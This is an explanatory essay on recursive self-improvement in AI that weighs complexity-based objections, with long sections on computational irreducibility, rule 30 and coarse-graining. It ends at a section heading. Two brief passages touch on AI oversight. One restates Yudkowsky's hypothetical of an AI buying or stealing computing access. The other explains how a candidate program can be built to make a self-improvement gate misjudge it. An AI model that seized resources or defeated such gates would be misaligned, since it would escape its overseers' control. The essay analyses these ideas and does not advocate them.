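# Complexity Limits and Recursive Self-Improvement: Computational Irreducibility, Fat Tails and AI That Rewrites Its Own Code

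## The argument and the loop it is about

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the means of making AI, and the improved system then does the same, repeatedly. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least the late 1950s, for most of that time as a thought experiment. It is now a practical matter, because AI models write much of the code at some of the companies that build them. Some people expect each round of improvement to make the next one easier, so that progress keeps accelerating. Others expect complexity to slow progress until it fades.

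I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good had already used the word "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) sketches a procedure in which people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would all happen in 1978.

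The weak spot is the word "unquestionably". Even if smarter machines design better machines, each improvement could be smaller than the last, in which case machines would keep improving without an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this into a question about returns on investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He starts with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above one. The corresponding futures for AI are a "fizzle" (k below one), a "combustion" (k slightly above one, roughly how the world economy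 has grown) and an "explosion" (k well above one).

In the more dramatic popular picture, a first "seed AI", slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, starts designing better AIs and immediately leaves people behind. This is the AI researcher François Chollet's summary, as quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Present-day work looks messier, and it helps to know what these systems are changing.

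### What gets improved

A modern AI model is a neural network whose abilities are stored in a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers who want a better model can change the training algorithm, the procedure for adjusting the weights. They can change the data, for instance by having a model solve problems and training it on the correct solutions. They can speed up the low-level code that runs the arithmetic on the chips, which makes every later training run cheaper. They can rewrite the programs around the model, which include its standing instructions, tools, memory and the code that determines when it stops. They can also train the weights further, in the laboratory or while the model is in use.

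AI systems now take part in all of these. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the system improves and by who checks the result. The phrase "an AI that rewrites its own code" applies most literally to the surrounding program, or harness, because an agent can open and edit those files. Neither people nor AI systems write the weights line by line, so to get better weights, a system has to improve the process that produces them.

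An improvement is recursive if it helps to produce further improvements, and many of these do not. A model that revises its draft of a translation produces a better translation, but the gain disappears when the session ends. A faster arithmetic routine is recursive because it makes the next model cheaper to train. Chen and colleagues also distinguish between improving a system against a fixed outside standard, such as a test suite or a proof checker, and changing the standard along with the system. Nearly all the papers they surveyed use a fixed standard. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio complains that nobody has said what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The complaint is fair, because a company whose staff use one model to help build the next is a much larger "self" than a program editing its own files.

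How long one trip around the loop takes matters as well as how much it adds. In Yudkowsky's example, the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same k and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The corresponding quantity in AI is the generation time, the time needed to go once around the self-improvement loop. It is central to Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which concludes that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

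How fast an AI can improve itself depends on what each round of improvement requires. A software loop is recursive self-improvement through better algorithms, code and training methods alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Researchers can try a small change to a training method in hours and a large one in weeks or months. If the loop also needs better chips, they must be designed, manufactured and installed, and a new chip factory takes years. If it needs experiments on materials, living cells or robots, the pace of laboratory work limits its speed. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the AI can reinvest its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first", but it can also buy or steal access to existing computers, which a strictly defined software loop excludes. An objection can therefore be strong against the slower loops and weak against the software loop. Other objections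 can be stronger against the software loop, because a fixed stock of chips caps the number of experiments that anyone can run.

### The complexity brake

The best-known early version of the complexity objection appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" in about 2045, when accelerating machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that running existing software on faster hardware would not be enough. They argued that people would also have to write much smarter software, and they thought this would first require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to such software that the argument considers: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating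 brains, or building something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves wrote that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they typically need more and more specialized knowledge, and their theories become more and more complicated. This brake slows progress at the point where the singularity requires it to speed up. Breakthroughs also come irregularly. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that working out the possible interactions among the two million neurons of a visual cortex would take on the order of ten million years. The estimate is based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

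*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) came out within days. It begins by suggesting that Allen had not read the book he was attacking, but its arguments are better than that opening. The main passages, reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), contain at least three separate replies.

Kurzweil thinks unpredictable technology projects add up to a predictable trend. He compares technology to a gas, whose overall behavior the laws of thermodynamics predict very precisely even though nobody can say where a given molecule will be. This is an appeal to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables and ignoring the detail beneath them. It partly answers the point about irregular breakthroughs. But physicists can explain why the averages of a gas are stable, while the evidence for technology trends is mostly that they have held so far.

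Kurzweil also disputes Allen's suggestion that every structure in the brain is unique. He argues that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Most of the wiring must therefore be repeated patterns, plus whatever experience adds. If so, understanding the brain would not require tracing every interaction, the task in Koch's estimate. Still, a short design may be very hard to find, and the behavior it produces may be very hard to predict. Kurzweil concedes that the translation from genome to brain "is not straightforward".

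Kurzweil's reply that has held up best, made almost in passing, is that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. This remained true. Today's language models came from training large networks on large amounts of text, without a finished theory of cognition, so Allen and Greaves were wrong that such a theory had to come first. But their more general observation, that a field gets harder to advance as it matures, does not depend on neuroscience and can apply to AI research too. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applies it explicitly in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). He allows that AI systems may improve continually, even exponentially, but says that the problems standing in the way of more intelligence might get harder even faster.

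### Four premises

Take the neuroscience out, add what other critics have contributed, and the complexity argument against self-improvement looks like this:

1. What a self-improving system must predict or redesign is complex in a technical sense.
2. Such complexity rules out shortcuts, so each gain costs more than the one before.
3. The cost rises faster than the improved system's ability to pay it.
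4. Real problems are fat-tailed, meaning that rare or extreme cases keep a large share of the total, so gains in code do not carry over to the world.

Therefore the loop fades.

We can't judge Premise 1 until someone picks a sense of "complex". Horgan (1995) reports in *From Complexity to Perplexity* that the physicist Seth Lloyd compiled a list of at least 31 definitions. One of them defines a thing's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by that measure the output of typing monkeys is more complex than *Finnegans Wake*. It is hard to see why complexity in this sense should hinder a machine trying to speed up its own training code. We also need to know whether the premise is about the successor's code, the successor's behavior, the search for a better design or the world in which the successor will act, because a proof about one of these may have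 no bearing on the others.

Yudkowsky does not accept premise 2, but he puts it in mathematical form when he describes the fizzle. The argument is that, for most interesting tasks in computer science, a linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself then gets back log(w), and if it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, the first return is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it raises the return by only about one part in a million, so the improvement all but stops on the second round.

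The conclusion does not follow from premise 2 alone. Suppose that each doubling of ability takes three times as much work as the last, and that a system twice as able works twice as fast. Each round then takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and the loop slows. Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much work as the last. The work still increases at every step, but each round takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the loop accelerates. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about two rates, how fast the work grows and how fast the system speeds up. Supporting it requires measuring both or giving a reason why one must be larger.

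A blog post from CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a case in which the skeptic would be right. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it has grown roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post draws this from chess, where returns to extra computing power diminish. It says that designing machines is very plausibly like chess in this respect, though nobody can know for sure. That is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably", but it falls well short of establishing premise 3.

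Premise 4 is about whether anybody outside a data center would notice the loop, while the other three are about whether it keeps going. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought up heavy-tailed distributions in a podcast interview, and Liron Shapira later recorded a response. Salvaggio's related worry is that recent gains in coding and mathematics, which owe much to a training method that rewards answers a computer can check automatically, may not mean models are advancing where no such check exists. One could reject premise 3 and still hold premise 4. But the two connect if AI research itself is full of rare, awkward cases, because the fat tail would then be inside the loop and increase the resources it needs.

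### Four ways to fail

"The loop fades" is vague, and some of the disagreement comes from people having different failures in mind.

The loop may never start. Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. For example, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition without speech recognition improving deep learning in turn. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2016, but it is harder to defend now. Chen and colleagues' survey cites Anthropic's account that its model Claude writes over 80 percent of the code the company merges, although people there still choose which research problems matter.

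The loop may also start and then slow down. Each round brings less improvement or takes longer, but progress continues. The T log T curve never flattens out, and a slow loop can get very far if nothing interrupts it.

A system can keep improving forever and still have a ceiling. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, with gains of one half, then a quarter, then an eighth, so the system never becomes twice as good as when it began. Yampolskiy (2015) looks for limits in computation itself that would restrict self-improving software. But the existence of a ceiling doesn't determine how high it is or how soon a system would reach it. Good considered a ceiling in 1962 and thought it "odds on" that it did not exist. Walsh thinks there may well be limits, but sees no reason to suppose either that humans are near them or that they lie far above us.

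Finally, the loop may run well in software but change little elsewhere, as premise 4 predicts. An early hint of this idea appears in an editor's note in the book that contained Good's 1962 essay. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and gave psychical research as an example.

Failing to reach a mathematical singularity does not belong on this list. Walsh points out that 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1, while an exponential such as 2 to the power t stays finite at every date. He adds that many believers in a technological singularity have claimed only exponential growth. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but still finite at every date. So a proof that AI progress cannot reach infinity in finite time would still allow a great deal of acceleration.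 Walsh himself expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and objected only to runaway improvement.

### What "Santa Fe-style" covers

Arguments of this kind are sometimes called "Santa Fe-style", after the Santa Fe Institute, a private research center in New Mexico. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and others founded it in 1984 to study complex systems across disciplines. Its subjects include adaptation in economies, immune systems and embryos, the structure of networks, and how the properties of an organism or a city change with its size (scaling). David Krakauer, the institute's president, organizes the field around entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation, according to The Transmitter's *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*.

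Little of this is a case against self-improving AI. The economist W. Brian Arthur, one of the institute's best-known figures, is famous for work on increasing returns, where an early lead makes further gains easier. That work, if it applies to the loop at all, supports those who expect acceleration. Research on fat tails does have roots at Santa Fe. Per Bak, a physicist on its faculty, argued that earthquakes, market swings and extinctions all follow the pattern of avalanches on a sandpile, with many small events and a few enormous ones. Physicists in Chicago experimented with real sand and did not find that pattern.

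"No shortcuts" is an odder fit. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who spent five years at the institute, describes in *The Genealogy of Complexity* (2021) a culture of physicists with great confidence in very simple models. They had concluded from their training that "details don't matter", a phrase Shalizi heard from Bak more than once, and people who believe that expect shortcuts to work. Others at the institute were gloomier. Jack Cowan, one of its founders, told Horgan that the institute's major discovery so far was that "it's very hard to do science on complex systems".

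The strict version of "no shortcuts" is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if its outcome cannot be found with substantially less computation than running it step by step. The lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* credit the concept to Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, in publications from 1985 and 2002. Wolfram spoke at one of the Santa Fe Institute's founding workshops in October 1984, and the published proceedings include his talk. But he never made his career there, and by 1986 he had set up his own complexity research center at the University of Illinois.

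## Computational irreducibility and what has been proved about it

Wolfram's standard examples of irreducibility are elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs that do anything interesting. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that changes in steps. A cell's next color depends only on its present color and the colors of its two neighbors. A rule specifies the next color for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 256 rules. Each rule's number is its eight next colors read as a binary number, in order from combination 111 down to 000. For example, 01011010 is rule 90, and 00011110 is rule 30.

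### Two rules and one black cell

Started from a single black cell, with white cells on both sides, the two rules produce these rows:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbors was black. If black is 1 and white is 0, each cell is the sum, modulo 2, of the two cells diagonally above it. The pattern is therefore Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers black and the even numbers white. The cell in row t at distance x to the right of the center is white if t + x is odd. Otherwise it is black if the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd and white if it is even.

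The coefficient C(t, k) can be enormous, but a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas makes it possible to tell whether it is odd without calculating it. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t. For the cell 920 places to the left of the center in row 1,000, k is (1,000 − 920)/2 = 40, or 101000 in binary, and t is 1,000, or 1111101000. Both 1s in 40 line up with 1s in 1,000, so the cell is black. Two places to the right, k is 41 (101001). Its last digit is 1 but the last digit of t is 0, so that cell is white. Running the automaton takes about a million cell updates to reach row 1,000 and about a trillion to reach row one million. For row one million, the digit test compares 20 digits.

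The method also works for other starting rows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) demonstrates it on the closely related rule 102, in which each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right neighbor. After two steps, each cell is the sum of its starting value and that of the cell two places to its right, because the cell between them is added twice and cancels out. Repeating the argument shows that a cell's color after 1,024 steps is the sum of two cells in the starting row, 1,024 places apart. Simulating those steps would take 524,800 updates.

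Under rule 90, one can work out the effects of two black cells separately and add them. This method fails for rule 30, which adds the left neighbor to the OR of the other two cells. OR is 1 if either cell or both are black, so two black cells have the same effect as one. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) writes the OR of b and c as b + c + bc modulo 2, and the product bc prevents the effects from separating.

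Still, an awkward formula does not prove that there is no shortcut. Rule 158 differs from rule 30 in only one of its eight cases, where three black cells produce a black cell instead of a white one. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that anyone can write down rule 158's rows directly. From one black cell, the even rows repeat 1110 and end with a 1, and the odd rows are 111 followed by repeats of 0011. Nobody has found a similar description of rule 30's whole pattern.

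### Wolfram's conjecture

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram conjectured that in most cases one cannot predict a physical system without tracing each step of its evolution. *A New Kind of Science* (2002), his book on simple programs, develops the idea. *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), a blog post summarizing the book, calls rule 30 irreducible because it has no shortcut program "as far as anyone knows", a qualification that is easily dropped when people repeat the claim.

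Wolfram's evidence was largely experimental. He ran the rules and sorted them into four classes by looking at pictures of their output. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns, class 3 rules produce patterns that look random, and class 4 rules produce localized structures that move and interact. He hypothesized that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

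His theoretical reason is the principle of computational equivalence, the book's central claim. It holds that almost every process whose behavior is not obviously simple carries out computations of equivalent sophistication. A predictor would have to be more sophisticated than such a process to find its outcome with less computation. The principle implies that neither people nor their computers are more sophisticated, so they can find the outcome only by doing about as much computation as the process does.

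The weak step in this argument is the one from sophistication to speed. Two machines can compute exactly the same things and still need very different amounts of time. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a string of letters is a palindrome. A one-tape Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape) needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the string's length. With two tapes, the number grows only in proportion to the length. So even if the principle were true, irreducibility would need a further argument.

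The principle is also not a theorem, since it doesn't define "almost every" or "obviously simple" exactly. The evidence for it is that some very simple systems are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting state. The most famous is rule 110, under which a white cell turns black if its right neighbor is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbors are black. Matthew Cook proved it universal, and his *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) describes how to translate any Turing machine into a starting row. Alex Smith later proved that a Turing machine with only two states and three colors is universal. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents that result as new evidence for the principle. The result is evidence that universality is common among simple programs, but nobody has proved rule 30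 universal.

Cosma Shalizi, the statistician quoted above, wrote one of the book's harshest reviews. He found many true but commonplace ideas about simple rules producing complex outcomes, a lot of dubious speculation, and one new result of mathematical importance, the universality of rule 110, which was proved by Cook rather than Wolfram. Irreducibility could be true even if the book is unoriginal, but Shalizi is right that Cook's theorem is the strongest one related to the conjecture. It proves that rule 110 is universal, not that it is irreducible.

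### A definition that can be tested

"No shortcut" is hard to define. The definition has to concern a single program that works for every n, because the fastest program for finding row 1,000 alone just prints that row. It has to compare how the work grows with n and ignore constant factors, since a standard theorem lets one speed up almost any Turing machine by any constant factor. It also can't require every program to pass through the automaton's exact rows, because a program could keep each row in a slightly altered form and correct it at the end. That program would fail the requirement even though it still follows the automaton step by step.

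Zwirn and Delahaye deal with this by defining what it means to follow nearly the same path. Let the simulation be the most efficient program that, given n, writes out the rows in order up to row n, and let T(n) be its running time. Another program approximates the simulation if it produces intermediate data for each row in order and a fixed second program can recover each row from its data in far fewer than T(n)/n steps, the simulation's average number of steps per row. The automaton is irreducible if every program that finds row n for all n approximates the simulation.

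They use this definition to prove something that Wolfram's informal version assumes: if an automaton is irreducible, no program can be faster than the most efficient simulation by more than a constant factor. The definition requires more than slowness, because an automaton does not qualify if some program takes just as long as the simulation but reaches the result by an unrelated method.

Zwirn and Delahaye did not show that any particular automaton is computationally irreducible. They list rules 30 and 110 as candidates, along with functions such as n! and the nth prime number, and call proving any of them irreducible an open problem. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes the irreducibility of rule 110 as still to be demonstrated. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues in which irreducibility seems to depend on how the problem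 is represented.

### The nearest theorems

Mathematicians have proved limits on how much some computations can be sped up. By the time hierarchy theorem, computers can solve strictly more problems when given sufficiently more time. For example, there are problems that a two-tape Turing machine can solve in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps. The proof constructs such a problem so that every faster program gets at least one answer wrong. This guarantees that hard problems exist, but it doesn't show that rule 30 is one of them.

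Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no method can predict all Turing machines more than about log² n times faster than running them, which comes close to Wolfram's idea. This limit applies only to methods that must work for all programs, so a predictor such as the formula for rule 90 can still be far faster on many individual programs.

The theorem also rules out some shortcuts for rule 110. Researchers originally assumed that rule 110 would need exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine. As Cook recounts, Neary and Woods showed that the slowdown is only polynomial, so rule 110 can imitate t steps of the machine in at most some fixed power of t steps. If someone could predict rule 110 from every starting row as quickly as rule 90, in time that grows only with the number of digits in t, they could predict every Turing machine about that quickly too, which would contradict the hierarchy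 theorem. The argument does not rule out a smaller saving, such as from t² steps to t, because the slowdown could cancel it out.

Other results concern parallel computers. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. The class NC contains those that can be solved much faster when many processors share the work. A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P can be quickly translated into it, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for all of P. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. Unless P equals NC, which most experts doubt, parallel processors can't reduce the time for this prediction to a power of log t, even if their number grows as a power of t.

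P-completeness is the best formal support for the intuition that some processes have to run one step after another. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves it for two simplified physical models of a moving fluid and lists sandpiles, which Per Bak made famous at Santa Fe, among the systems for which others had proved it. But complicated-looking behavior is not enough to show that a prediction problem is P-complete, so researchers have to prove each case separately. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a voting rule in which cells can change in only one direction. In one dimension, its prediction problem can be solved with fast parallel methods, but the problem is P-complete for a two-dimensional version.

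P-completeness is weaker than irreducibility. It relies on the unproved assumption that P and NC differ, and it applies only to the hardest starting rows, so the row with one black cell may be easy. It also doesn't rule out a faster method on a single processor. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) overstates the result when it says that finding the value of a cell in rule 110 requires simulating every step "without shortcuts".

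Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reviewed *A New Kind of Science* in 2002. He showed that standard techniques from his field could answer some of the book's questions about complexity. He also argued that Wolfram's proposal for a deterministic theory beneath quantum mechanics could not be compatible with both special relativity and the observed correlations between entangled particles. The first point matters more here, because computer scientists already had precise definitions of hard prediction and had proved theorems about them, and these definitions are narrower than "irreducible".

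Wolfram observes, in the text of his book on the Wolfram Science site, that decades of complexity theory produced almost no firm lower bounds on the difficulty of computations. He proposes listing every small program and checking which is fastest. His *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026) returns to this approach and gives absolute lower bounds for Turing machines up to a given size. These bounds are theorems, but a slightly larger machine may still do the same computation faster.

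### The rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the center column of rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often on average?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least an amount of effort proportional to n?

The numerical evidence agrees with Wolfram's expectations. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column does not become periodic in its first billion steps. *A New Kind of Science* reports that 500,768 of its first million cells are black. Neither figure is a proof, since the column could behave differently further on.

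All three problems were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a personal research site. A manuscript called *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026) appeared on an open repository in March. Its title describes the result as "unconditional", but its summary assumes "explicit stability and spectral gap conditions". Mathematicians writing about rule 30 in September still treated the problems as open.

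Progress in 2026 was modest. Erica Jen had proved decades earlier that if a rule 30 pattern starts from finitely many black cells, at most one of its columns can ever become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column of such a pattern can eventually stay one color forever, which rules out a period of one. It is still unknown whether a column can end up alternating between the two colors or repeating with a longer period.

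*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) looks at one type of shortcut, a machine that reads the binary digits of a row number and outputs the color of the cell in that row. A small machine can do this for a column of rule 90. If one exists for rule 30's center column, reading the digits from the least significant upward, it needs at least 8,191 states.

The third problem concerns computational effort, and even a "yes" would leave room for a shortcut. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) explains that running rule 30 directly to row n takes about n² cell updates, while the prize asks only whether the effort must grow at least as fast as n. A method that took n^1.5 steps would be consistent with a "yes" and would still need 1,000 times fewer steps than the simulation at row one million. After 40 years of attention to rule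 30, nobody has proved even that the effort must grow at least as fast as n.

### Predictable at a coarser scale

Even if some processes are irreducible, people might still be able to predict useful things about them, because they rarely need to know the state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on all 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They published a longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, in 2006.

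Coarse-graining here means dividing the row into blocks of N cells and replacing each block with a single value, which discards information. A new rule predicts the coarse picture exactly, without using the detail, if it passes the same test for every starting row: running the original rule for N steps and then replacing the blocks must give the same result as replacing the blocks first and then running the new rule for one step. If the results differ for even one starting row, the attempt fails, and one has to try another block size or another way of replacing blocks. Even with blocks of four cells, there are 65,534 ways to assign a value to each possible block, excluding the two that give every block the same value.

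Rule 146, one successful case, produces a random-looking class 3 pattern. If we divide the pattern into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are black, the resulting coarse pattern follows rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbors are black. Solid black regions therefore shrink from the edges at a steady rate, so we can predict when one will vanish.

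The detail that this discards still affects how rule 146 evolves. Replacing one block that is not entirely black with another such block can change the fine pattern over a wider and wider area as time goes on. The resulting futures are hard to tell apart in advance, but they all look the same in the coarse picture, so the large-scale behavior can be predictable even when the detail is not.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an artificial case that makes this obvious. Each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and neither affects the other. The letters make the whole system universal, but anybody who cares only about the digits can ignore the letters.

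They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and color-swapped versions. They did not know whether these failures had a deep reason, but suspected that they had run out of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 more cases in which one elementary rule coarse-grains to another, all with blocks of five or six cells.

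Many of the coarse-grainings behind the figure of 240 are not very useful. One for rule 110 merges only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks, which leaves a rule with 63 colors. Another reduces rule 110 to rule 0, where every cell turns white immediately. It works because the pattern 01010 can never appear after the starting row, and the coarse rule predicts only that absence. The coarse-graining of rule 146 is much more interesting, but nobody has proved that rule irreducible.

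Israeli and Goldenfeld call rule 110 irreducible, which seems to contradict Zwirn and Delahaye only because the two pairs define the word differently. In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" interchangeably with "undecidable", meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer certain questions about the system's unlimited future, just as none can always determine whether a program will ever halt. Rule 110 is undecidable in this sense because it is universal. But anyone can find row n by running the rule, and we can't infer from undecidability whether there is a quicker way.

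With blocks of two cells, coarse-graining worked for about a third of the elementary rules, but it works for a randomly chosen four-color rule only about once in 16 million attempts. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain the difference by arguing that a large-scale rule is far from random. Its table may be huge, but a short program can generate it from the original rule's eight outputs. Their numerical experiments suggest that almost every automaton has some coarse description at a large enough scale. They have not proved this, and part of the evidence comes from trivial cases like the missing pattern in rule 110.

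The experiments give some support to Kurzweil's comparison between technology and a gas, because they show that simple large-scale behavior can arise even in systems whose details seem impossible to predict. They also show that observers cannot freely choose the simple variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld agree with earlier work by Shalizi and Cristopher Moore that the system determines which coarse descriptions work and observers choose among those, which may leave out what they want to know.

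### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts much of this. He says that irreducible systems contain "pockets of reducibility", parts or aspects that can be predicted quickly, and has argued more recently that there are always infinitely many of them. On this view, scientists find these pockets and work within them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a modest pocket of reducibility in Rule 110. Many blocks of cells cannot appear after the first few steps, so a table of precomputed results can leave them out. For blocks of 21 cells, this shrinks the table to about 3 percent of its full size. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls savings like this "superficial reducibility" because at any given scale they reduce the work by a constant factor and do not change how it grows. Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that the label would be wrong if the share of impossible blocks approached 100 percent at larger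 scales, but they did not know whether it does.

Rule 30 has a much better one along its right edge. The outermost cell is always black. The cell just inside it always has a black cell directly above, so the OR in the rule gives 1 and the cell takes the opposite color of its upper-left neighbor, which is the corresponding cell in the previous row. It is therefore black in odd rows and white in even ones, so we know it is white in row one trillion without running rule 30 that far. The page "Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler" explains that every diagonal parallel to the right edge repeats forever, with a period that is a power of two.

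The periods soon become too long to help much. The 54th diagonal, for example, repeats only every 4,194,304 rows. The center cell of row t lies t diagonals in from the edge, so the pocket of reducibility near the edge has not yet helped anyone answer Wolfram's prize questions about the center column.

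## Whether irreducibility stops a program from improving itself

Suppose that Wolfram is right and AI systems are as irreducible as rule 30 appears to be. Then nobody, not even another AI, could work out everything a new system will do in much less time than the system takes to do it. Even so, a program designing its own successor only needs to find a candidate that scores higher than the current version, and it can learn the score by running the candidate.

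Multiplying matrices is most of the computation in training a neural network. A program can test a rewritten matrix multiplication routine by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs and running times. Irreducibility implies that such a test takes about one run. It doesn't imply that runs need more computation in each round or that good candidates get rarer, and premises 2 and 3 of the complexity argument need something like that. If one candidate in 1,000 is an improvement and each takes an hour to test, the search takes about 1,000 hours on one machine, or about an hour on 1,000 machines. If the improvement then doubles the speed of testing, the next search takes half as long, provided that good candidates are still as common. How common they are depends on the space of possible designs, which is a separate question from irreducibility.

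A score also contains far less information than a full account of behavior. If a system attempts 10,000 problems drawn at random from a large collection, its success rate will usually be within one percentage point of its rate on the whole collection. This margin is the same for simple and irreducible systems, but it applies only to problems like those in the collection. A system that gets all 10,000 right might also still fail on about three in every 10,000 problems in the whole collection.

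Irreducibility matters more when a run is slow. The only sure test of a new training method may be a full training run, which can take weeks and lengthens the generation time. Irreducibility also matters to anyone who wants a guarantee about every situation the successor could meet, because no number of runs can provide one. Such a guarantee requires a proof, and mathematicians have shown that there are limits to what can be proved.

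### What no program can decide

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always do this correctly. If one could, we could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way. A general method would also have settled Fermat's Last Theorem, because a program that searches for a counterexample stops only if it finds one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that no counterexample exists.

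Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as outputting 1 when given 0 or playing better chess than a given program. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code's text, such as its length.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this to a self-improving system with a gate, a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects each proposed change. If the current version outputs 0 and any program that outputs 1 counts as an improvement, the gate will misjudge a candidate that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on the candidate's own code, and outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate either accepts this candidate when it is no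 improvement or rejects it when it is one. Adding coin flips doesn't help, because one could convert a random gate that errs at most a third of the time into a perfect gate without randomness. Such a candidate still exists if the gate's code is kept secret, though it is harder to find.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and that it doesn't rule out self-improvement. A gate can judge most useful candidates correctly even if it misjudges perverse ones. Their theorems also don't cover gates that consult a human.

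### Programs written to be provable

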